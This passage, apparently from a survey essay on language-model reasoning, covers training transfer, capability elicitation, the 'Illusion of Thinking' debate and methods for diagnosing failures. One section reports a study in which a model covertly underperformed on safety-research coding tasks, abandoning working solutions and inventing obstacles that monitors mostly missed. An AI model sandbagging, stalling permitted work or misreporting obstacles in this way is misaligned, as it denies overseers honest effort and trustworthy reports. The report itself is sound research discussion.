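The order of training also mattered. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on science. Training on mathematics first raised that score to 40.8%, but training on mathematics afterwards lowered it to 25.4%, so improving one kind of reasoning can damage another.

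### Games and algebra

*Reasoning Gym* is a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used it to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Training on games raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score by 29.1 percentage points and its geometry score by 22.3.

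The model may have improved at algebra because training on games taught it something useful for many tasks, such as working through a problem in order or giving the answer in the right form. It is unlikely to have improved because it had become good at games, since in a related experiment, training on games raised its score on a game it had not practised only from 0% to 3.3%. The training gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.2 for correct formatting. The reported scores exclude the extra reward, but a checking program may still reject a right answer that it can't read. Before training, the model scored only 0.8% on the library's geometry problems but 48.5% on MATH, so formatting may have lowered its geometry score.

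Transfer to established tests was mixed. After training on the library's mathematical problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error. Training on algebra and training on games each lowered scores on abstract grid puzzles by about two points.

Later experiments with other models complicate the pattern further. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with only 5.0 for training on mathematics. Simulation can therefore benefit from training on other kinds of problem, but the benefit depends on the kind. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion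 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Transfer therefore depends on the model as well as the two kinds of problem. All these models are small by current standards, and the results may not hold for the leading ones.

### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

A developer can also train a model to imitate worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared this with reinforcement learning in Qwen models trained on mathematics. It tested five skills separately: calculating, listing all the possibilities, simulating a process, recalling facts, and finding errors in an argument.

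Reinforcement learning kept the five skills fairly balanced, on physics problems as well as mathematics. Supervised training produced uneven results. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it roughly tripled the score for finding errors, but the scores for listing and simulating fell below those of the original model. Neither method transferred much to tasks that require little reasoning. The two methods changed the 14-billion-parameter model's weights by similar amounts, so the size of the change does not explain why supervised training did more damage.

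A balanced profile is not itself evidence of transfer, because a model that had learned nothing would also keep its old balance. The tripled score may also exaggerate the improvement. A model got credit for finding an error only if it wrote out an explicit check of its own work, and supervised training used solutions by a larger model that may often have included such checks. The trained model could have copied this habit without becoming equally good at checking.

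Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that supervised training harmed Gemma more than it harmed Qwen. The worked solutions came from another Qwen model, so they probably resembled what the Qwen student would have written. But supervised training does not always transfer worse than reinforcement learning, since the Qwen student did better on GPQA's hardest questions than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

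### Does training create an ability or draw it out?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They found that a trained model does better on a single try, but the original catches up or overtakes it when both get many tries. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) would class this as an improvement in efficiency. It counts training as expanding a model's capability only if the trained model can solve a problem that the original could not solve with any number of tries.

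That definition is too strict to apply literally. A language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited tries the original would eventually solve everything. Researchers therefore set a limit, such as 1,024 tries, and the outcome can depend on the limit they choose. A high limit also makes it easier to succeed by luck. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

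Du and colleagues found clear evidence for Yue's view on easier problems. They took 29 GSM8K questions that a small model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved each question at least once in 64 tries. On average, 23.5% of its tries succeeded, which is too many for luck to be a likely explanation.

Other results vary with the task and the model. On AIME, Cheng, Hao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over the original model when each had 64 tries, but their 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that the originals did not. The researchers also found that changing how randomly a model picks its words could partly restore the variety it lost in training. Low scores with many tries may therefore reflect the sampling settings as well as the model's abilities.

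Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that training most often raised accuracy with one try but lowered it with 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics. One exception was BoxNet, a task from *Reasoning Gym*. After training only on mathematics, their Qwen model's accuracy on BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024.

They offer a mathematical model in which training changes only how often a language model picks each strategy. In an idealised limit, the language model keeps the strategies that training favoured most, in their old proportions, and drops the rest. If it carries out every suitable strategy perfectly, its chance of success on a new problem becomes

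P(success after training) = P₀(favoured and suitable) / P₀(favoured),

where P₀ is the probability of picking such a strategy before training.

Suppose a model tries every case 30% of the time, works backwards 10% of the time, and applies a familiar formula 60% of the time. Training on puzzles favours the first two strategies, so their shares rise to 75% and 25%, and the model stops using the formula. On an algebra problem that requires trying every case, its success rate rises from 30% to 75%, although it has not learned a new strategy or become better at using an old one. On a problem that requires the formula, its success rate falls from 60% to zero, and more attempts don't help. A change in how often the model uses each strategy could therefore explain transfer, forgetting and the loss of variety.

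To see whether strategies changed in practice, the researchers compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions from before training with 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16. Some of these strategies may be new, but a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

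*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving the simple steps they consist of. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. Both sides of the dispute could accept that the training made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, and that this let it solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

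If a capacity has to be stable, a model that finds the answer once in a thousand tries does not yet have it, and training that makes the model reliable creates the capacity even if every step was already familiar. But how strongly transfer supports a general capacity depends on the source of the improvement. If training on puzzles draws out mathematical skills the model already had, its original low score underestimated its competence, and puzzles and mathematics may share little beyond the habits that make those skills usable. Transfer is much better evidence if the training creates a new ability that also works in an unrelated subject.

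Transfer has mostly been strongest where training seems to draw out skills the model already has. In Cheng, Hao and colleagues' experiments, training on other subjects easily improved mathematics, but logic needed its own training. They thought the model was more likely to be learning something new in logic. BoxNet is a possible exception, though a change in how often the model used rare strategies could also explain the result. Pretraining may already have given these models a general ability to reason, but experiments that begin after pretraining can't show whether it did.

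### Do different tasks use the same mechanism?

Researchers can also study a model's reasoning by changing its internal activity and seeing whether its answer changes. Reading the activity is not enough, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. For example, a probe might recover the order of a queue from a model that is answering by matching words. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) sets out three tests. A mechanism is necessary if suppressing it makes reasoning worse, sufficient if activating it makes reasoning better, and specific if doing the same to comparable parts of the network has no such effect.

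Du and colleagues found a small set of internal features that passed two of these tests. Suppressing them substantially reduced accuracy in mathematics, while suppressing comparable features had almost no effect. But activating the original set in the untrained model produced only a small fraction of the gain from reinforcement learning. The features seem to be part of a longer computation that the model has to carry out, so activating them alone does not turn reasoning on.

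Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mechanisms in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of problems with a small difference that changed the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They gave each neuron (a small processing unit in the network) the score

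(activity on one problem − activity on the other) × effect of the neuron's activity on the answer.

Each task's highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's top neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

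| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Other tasks in the domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Arithmetic, logic and code therefore seem to share some machinery that physical and social reasoning use much less. This is evidence against both a single mechanism for all reasoning and a completely separate mechanism for each task. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) found that disrupting the parts of models that help them reason about other minds also made them worse at working out what a speaker means, which suggests that these two social skills share a mechanism too.

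Han and colleagues' method could miss a more general mechanism. A neuron that is equally active on both problems in a pair scores zero, however much the model depends on it. A component that keeps track of the steps in any argument might behave this way. The tasks also required only a short answer without written reasoning, and a model working through a long problem might rely more on shared processes.

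A shared mechanism may also depend on content. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared people and language models on questions about everyday situations, such as whether a bowl of soup on a table gets warmer or colder after someone turns on the stove. Some neurons in the models responded to the structure of a situation and others to its particular content. Disturbing both kinds showed that the content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the models' resemblance to people. Reading the neurons' activity alone would have revealed the information about structure, but not that it contributed less to this resemblance.

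People answered correctly only 71% of the time, so a model can answer as people do and still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, and their answers resembled people's less. The mechanism behind human-like answers in smaller models may therefore differ from the one that lets stronger models answer correctly.

### Is "reasoning" the wrong word?

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what language models do. A language model picks each token based on a limited amount of preceding text, which makes it a type of Markov process. Højer argues that any logical consistency in its output comes from regularities in the training text, because neither the network's design nor its training enforces rules of logic. He prefers to call the process "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data.

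Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model follows logic. Let κ(y | x) be the probability that the model continues text x with y. The model follows a rule with error at most δ if

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

whenever the rule leads from x to y. A second quantity, ε, limits how much the probabilities for the next token may change when someone rewords x without changing its logic. A perfectly consistent model would have δ = 0 and ε = 0. Højer does not think that low values would establish reasoning, because they would show only that the model's probabilities are stable.

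The Markov description does not show whether a language model can reason soundly, because the next state of any computer with finite memory depends only on its current state, even when the computer is running a program that proves theorems. Højer is right that training does not guarantee logical consistency, but it would be an instance of the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against to conclude that a network cannot learn a rule nobody built into it.

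Studdiford and Lupyan question the contrast between models and people. They tested 142 people and 46 models, and small changes in wording or content often misled both. People did better on questions about whether someone was north of a distant city than on similar questions about a painting, although the geometry is the same. People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same questions again, so carelessness was not the main cause. If people are reasoning when they answer such questions, sensitivity to content alone does not prove that a language model is not reasoning.

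This reply is weaker for formal problems, because people who misjudge everyday situations may still be able to follow a rule carefully in a proof. It also doesn't rule out that both people and models answer the everyday questions without reasoning. Højer and his critics could agree on every test result and still disagree about what counts as reasoning, because he thinks it requires a logical process and not just consistent answers.

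## When does a failure show that the capacity is missing?

By the early 1980s, psychologists had collected many cases of people failing reasoning tests, and philosophers disputed whether these failures showed that people reason badly. Researchers now consider the explanations from that debate when a language model fails. The model may have slipped or misread the question, the test may have required something besides reasoning, or the model may lack the ability.

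### The dispute about people

In one version of the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, each of four cards has a left and a right half, one of which is masked. Card A shows a circle on the left, B no circle on the left, C a circle on the right and D no circle on the right. People have to say which masks they must remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The answer is A and D, because only those cards could break the rule. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) reports that five of 128 university students got this right. The most common wrong answers were A with C, and A alone. But 22 of 24 people succeeded when they had to check a rule with the same logical form, that every sealed envelope has a fivepenny stamp.

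In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment of this kind could show human reasoning competence to be faulty. We have no independent authority against which to check a rule of inference, he argued, so we justify it by showing that it fits ordinary people's considered intuitions about particular inferences. In his view, a psychologist who wants to describe human competence must start from the same intuitions, leaving out slips and distractions, so the competence cannot fall short of the standard. He concluded that wrong answers must come from misleading test conditions, a lack of schooling in a subject such as statistics, or an experimenter who applied the wrong standard.

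Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, replied with evidence about who makes the errors. They considered four explanations: passing slips, limited mental capacity, a wrong standard, and a different understanding of the task. People who failed one task were more likely to fail another, which would not happen if the errors were passing slips. On most tasks, the most able people favoured the experimenters' answers, which they should not have done if the experimenters' standard were wrong. Limited capacity explained some of the errors, but people of similar ability still differed, partly according to how open-minded their thinking was.

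The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and several kinds of reasoning task, so intelligence accounts for only about 4% to 12% of the variation in scores on those tasks. Even that link is hard to interpret, because rationality tests usually present novel problems, and tests of fluid intelligence also measure the ability to solve novel problems, as *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) notes.

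Stanovich and West's evidence counts strongly against explaining people's errors as random slips, but it doesn't refute Cohen's argument about where standards come from. That argument doesn't apply to language models, because nobody derives the rules of logic from a model's intuitions, so a model could fall short of them throughout. Stanovich and West's method does apply to models. It involves working out what each explanation of a failure predicts, then looking for the predicted difference.

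### What it means for a model to try

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present. One genuine failure counts against the claim that a capability is robustly present, at least if that claim allows no exceptions. It is only weak evidence that the capability is absent, because a model with a partial capability would also fail sometimes.

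Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that makes the difference clearer. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, there must be a set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which outputs that are best explained as directed at the task reliably succeed across the relevant questions.

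"Trying" in this sense requires no will or intention. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for it by changing the question. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt also contains an instruction to reply "57" whatever the question, the reply is correct but won't change with the numbers, so it is no evidence that the model can add. To evaluate a capability, a tester asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail this test and checks how many of the rest are right. If few outputs remain, the result is weak evidence.

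The definition helps explain why some interventions change scores. Showing a model example questions with answers can make it more likely to attempt the intended task, and asking it for intermediate steps makes it more likely to succeed when it does attempt the task. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries to fulfil them, and may leave the underlying ability intact.

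The test for whether a model is trying to do a task checks that its answers change with relevant details and not with irrelevant ones. This test can give the wrong result in both directions. If a model always answers "yes" because it cannot follow the premises, its answers don't change with relevant details, so the tester would discard them instead of counting them as failures. A model that adds correctly and then reports one too many passes the test, because its answer changes with the numbers and not with the wording, even though its output is not directed at the correct sum. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour cannot always settle what best explains an output and that testers may have to examine the model's internal activity.

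Under their definition, one prompt that works is enough to show that a model has a capability, but no number of failures can rule out a better prompt that nobody has tried. Anyone who claims that a capability is missing therefore has to specify a range of conditions, such as the prompts and settings that users will have.

### Demands that have nothing to do with the inference

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* against assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence. They call this mistake auxiliary oversight because it ignores auxiliary factors that lower performance but are not part of the ability being tested.

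An auxiliary factor may be an extra task. Hu and Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better, and also compared the probabilities that the models gave to each. The probabilities often showed more sensitivity than the answers, so some models could evidently track grammar without being able to answer questions about it. Van Duijn and colleagues cite similar work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues on understanding other minds, in which a model that cannot answer in the required format may still show the ability in the probabilities it gives to different completions.

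Too little computation can also hide an ability. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it picks a word. They gave it a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars but needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same weights throughout, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Memorised answers can interfere with an ability too. Small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, formed a general method while memorised answers were still lowering their scores on new problems.

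Unequal conditions can make models look worse than people. In an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback and the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. This supports Firestone's argument, summarised in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, that giving people and machines a task in different ways can hide what each can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that researchers may demand near-perfect accuracy from models while excusing mistakes by people.

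It can be hard to decide whether a demand is auxiliary. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or surpassed people on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did much worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

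Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible because counting is conceptually separate from analogy. But a defender could excuse almost any failure by calling the part that went wrong auxiliary, so such an excuse should come with a test. If a model solves the shuffled puzzles once it has a numbered copy of the new alphabet, counting was the obstacle. If it still fails, trouble with counting doesn't excuse the failure.

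### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which set off the best-known dispute about what a model's failures show. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In the river-crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked them.

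On each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, then shortened near the point of collapse, although the models had tokens left. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that generalise to harder puzzles.

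Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He objected that the largest Hanoi solutions did not fit within the output limit and that models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list short. He also pointed out that no solution exists for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so the models had received zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The models he tried did well when he asked instead for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks.

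The output limit could explain the failures on 15 disks, but it is a weaker explanation for those on 10. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 15-disk solution takes about 330,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000. A 10-disk solution has 1,023 moves and takes only about 10,000 tokens, yet the models were already failing at that size. They might still have run out of room if they wrote the moves several times while reasoning, but their reasoning traces were shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, which is evidence against this. The models' success at writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is also hard to interpret, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall.

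Rare errors can make a model's success rate collapse on longer puzzles without any change in its ability. If a model gets each move right with an independent probability of 99.9%, it will complete 88% of 7-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles (0.999¹²⁷), 36% of 10-disk puzzles and under 2% of 12-disk puzzles. Accumulated errors can't explain every failure, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few river-crossing examples of that size in training.

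Later experiments supported parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models work through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed most of the pressure on output length. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. When river-crossing puzzles were solvable, the models succeeded with over 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because more than five pairs can cross only if the boat holds at least four people, and with a boat that size, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and these steps can be repeated until everyone is across.

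In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves, gave each one to a separate call to a small model, and used votes among repeated answers to remove errors. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This shows that a model that fails to write out a long solution may still be able to choose each move well. It doesn't show that the model could solve the puzzle alone, because it had outside help with planning and keeping track.

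The original experiment is still good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in one attempt, even with the algorithm in the prompt. This limitation is important for anyone who wants to delegate such a procedure. But the experiment does not show that the models' reasoning on smaller puzzles was an illusion, and the scores on impossible puzzles show nothing about the models.

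### Does brittleness disprove a general capacity?

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general form of the argument from brittleness. A model that has a capacity should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough. If a model fails on one such task, we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes elsewhere.

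People who think language models can reason agree that failures can be evidence against this, but they think critics often give failures too much weight. For example, early models notoriously miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. It has to know how the tokens are spelled as well as how to count, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that it can't count.

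How much a failure should lower our confidence that a model has a capacity depends on how often a capable model would fail the same item. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the model has the capacity, and a model without it would fail the item 60% of the time. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, one failure lowers the chance to about 8%. If the item includes a confusing picture that would make a capable model fail half the time, one failure lowers it only to about 45%.

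Grzankowski and colleagues also compare models' errors with people's. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. Models have made a similar error with an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". They answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother even in a version where the mother was dead. We don't conclude from the Moses error that people cannot reason, and we shouldn't conclude it about models from the riddle alone.

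This comparison has limits, because we have much other evidence that people can reason, while whether models can is still in dispute. Failing the riddle is still good evidence that the model relied on a familiar answer. A tester could ask the model to reread the question. If it then corrected its answer, that would suggest it can use the changed detail but didn't at first.

Grzankowski and colleagues raise two further problems for critics. First, a new test item has to differ enough from the training text to rule out recall, but nobody has established how much is enough. Second, critics must decide which features of human reasoning are essential to the capacity, because an unfamiliar pattern of errors may show only that a model reasons differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf likewise argue that a model with a general method of addition can add even if people use another method.

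Stoljar and Zhang (2024) make a more ambitious argument in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*. They argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. They also hold that thinkers are by nature rational, and conclude that ChatGPT does not think. The argument is valid, because if ChatGPT were a thinker, the premises would imply that it is both rational and not rational.

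The claim that thinkers are by nature rational resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can ascribe beliefs only to something we treat as rational. Stich objected that people who fail the selection task plainly have beliefs about the cards. Some still insisted that they needed to see only card A, even after card D had shown the rule to be false. Stich's objection no longer applies if thinkers need only be rational to some degree, but Stoljar and Zhang then have to show that ChatGPT falls below that degree. That is an empirical claim, and it may be true of one version of ChatGPT and not the next. Even if their argument succeeds, it shows only that ChatGPT doesn't think. On a functional account of reasoning, ChatGPT might still draw warranted inferences.

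### Models that may not be attempting the task

A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that a base model's mistakes are poor evidence about its ability to reason, because we can't assume it was trying to answer correctly. For example, it might continue a question the way a textbook sometimes does, with a wrong answer followed by an explanation of the mistake. A program that reads only the answer would record an error.

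Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 pairs of unfinished arguments. The valid ones had the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the invalid ones had "Sam made dinner" as the second premise. A model can complete both kinds by picking the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that followed it. This gives the valid conclusion "Sam made dinner" for the first kind and the fallacy "Ann had lunch" for the second. Most of the models followed this pattern on most prompts of both kinds. One small Gemma model followed it less often on the invalid prompts, but Chan and colleagues found that such models tended to produce other irrelevant or invalid conclusions.

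The valid completions are therefore weak evidence of logical ability. It is less clear whether the invalid ones show a lack of it, since the models may only have been producing likely text. Chan and colleagues recommend testing models trained to follow instructions, because their errors are more likely to be failed attempts at reasoning. Their experiment did not include such models, so it doesn't show how much that training would help.

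A model trained to follow instructions may still not make a full effort. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research, and about 16% when matched tasks were framed as research on making models more capable. Because the tasks were matched, a lack of programming skill cannot easily explain the difference. The safety score alone would have understated the model's demonstrated performance by more than a third.

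OpenAI staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without openly refusing, and the company's monitoring systems mostly missed this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

Unwillingness of this kind explains only the six-point gap between the two scores. Even under the more favourable framing, the model failed about 84% of the items, perhaps mostly because they were too difficult. But it may be able to score higher than 16%, because a model that held back equally under both framings would show no gap.

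### What to do with a failed item

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a single failed item as an observation, not a diagnosis. To find the cause, a tester can change one condition at a time, starting with the checks that need the fewest resources and those that could make later checks pointless. The checks below follow that order.

| Step | What the tester does | What success at this step suggests |
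|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the question, the answer key and the program that reads the answer | The item or the scoring was at fault |
| 2 | Repeat the item unchanged | The model can do it, but unreliably |
| 3 | Allow more output and more reasoning | A limit on length or computation hid the ability |
| 4 | Clarify the instructions and change the stated purpose | The model was not fully attempting the task |
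| 5 | Change the wording, subject or format but keep the inference | Something in the presentation caused the failure |
| 6 | Supply correct intermediate results | The fault lies in an earlier step |
| 7 | Train a copy briefly on a few examples | The ability may have been present but hard to bring out |

Step 1 would have revealed that the river crossings were unsolvable, and it would also reveal when a proof was rejected only for its notation. If a model failed all of 30 independent tries at step 2, that would show with 95% confidence that its success rate under those conditions is below about 10%.

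*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists other conditions that a tester should record, including temperature, tools and whether the model runs through a chat interface. Tools can remove an irrelevant demand, such as long arithmetic, but a logic solver would do the reasoning that the tester wants to measure. A tester who tries 20 prompts should also test the best one again on new items, since it may have done well by chance.

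For step 6, *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares a model's ordinary success rate on a task with its success rates when the prompt supplies correct or false results for the preceding steps. Suppose a model correctly names the third person in a queue 40% of the time. If the rate rises to 95% when the prompt gives the correct order, the model had trouble working out the order. If the rate stays near 40%, the model has trouble finding the third person in a list. If the prompt gives a false order and the model names the third person in it, the answer to the original question is wrong, but the model has reasoned correctly from the order it was given.

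*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or adjusting a model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Step 7 bears on this distinction because success after a little training suggests that much of the ability was already there, though the model may also have learned a shortcut from the examples. A network can also contain the right information and misuse it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) compares this to a traveller who gets lost every time because they hold an accurate map the wrong way round.

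The evidence for a missing capacity is strongest when the failure persists through the first six steps, recurs on new problems that need the same inference, and disappears on control problems that don't. The controls should match the failed items in length, vocabulary and answer format. For example, a model might find and copy any sentence from a description of a queue, and answer correctly when one sentence contains the answer, but do no better than chance when it has to combine two, even with only three people in the queue. Length, reading and format could not explain that pattern. If the same model combined sentences correctly in short queues and failed only in long ones, the tester would have found a limit on how far the model can apply the inference, and that limit may depend on how much reasoning the model is allowed.

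## What does a general capacity tell us about a single answer?

Suppose testers find that a model solves 95% of the problems in some range. A user then asks it a new question from that range and gets an answer with a supporting argument. The user can rely on the model's record, check the argument, or both. How much weight the record deserves depends partly on what makes a belief justified, which philosophers dispute, and partly on which record applies to the question.

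### Reliability or evidence?

According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) argues for this view from examples. We consider beliefs justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly produce true beliefs, but not when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often produce false ones. Even a belief that could not have been false can be unjustified. In one of Goldman's cases, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning.

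Even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman calls a reasoning process conditionally reliable if enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are true. He considers a conclusion justified if such a process produced it from justified premises. Most tests of sound reasoning measure something close to conditional reliability, because the tester supplies the premises and asks what follows. So even for a reliabilist, a capacity for sound reasoning does not justify an answer that rests on unjustified premises.

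If reliabilism is right, we must consider how reliable the process behind an answer is in general to fully assess whether the answer is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes two cases that count against the theory. In the first, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think so, and it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Many philosophers think his belief is unjustified, despite its reliable source. In the second, a demon gives people experiences just like ours, but nothing they seem to see is real. Their beliefs seem as justified as ours, although their perception is unreliable.

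Evidentialists hold that a belief's justification depends on how well it fits the believer's evidence. On this view, a good proof justifies its conclusion for anyone who can follow it, even if the model that wrote it is usually wrong. But a model's record can be evidence too. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that an accurate model's output supports what it states, so believing it can fit a user's evidence if nothing conflicts with it. The two theories therefore often agree about a user who knows the model's record, but they disagree about a user who trusts a reliable model for no reason and so is in much the same position as Norman. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) surveys theories that combine the two approaches.

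Virtue epistemologists ask whether a success came from an ability. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Similarly, a model that can reason well might answer a particular question from memory, in which case its correct answer would not come from its ability to reason.

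A success can also come from an ability that usually fails. In his best season, the baseball player Ted Williams got a hit in about four of every ten official at-bats, but his hits were not luck. OpenAI's model solved about 9% of the open problems it was given, and a correct proof can show real mathematical ability. But the 9% rate gives little reason to expect its next attempt to succeed.

### Which record applies?

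Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, object that reliabilists have not identified the process that has to be reliable. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and forms the belief that there is a maple tree nearby. The process that produced this belief belongs to several types, including vision, identifying trees by their leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last type is generally unreliable because most solid obstructions, unlike the window, are opaque. A reliabilist needs a principled way to choose among the types that gives plausible verdicts about justification without simply assessing the believer's evidence.

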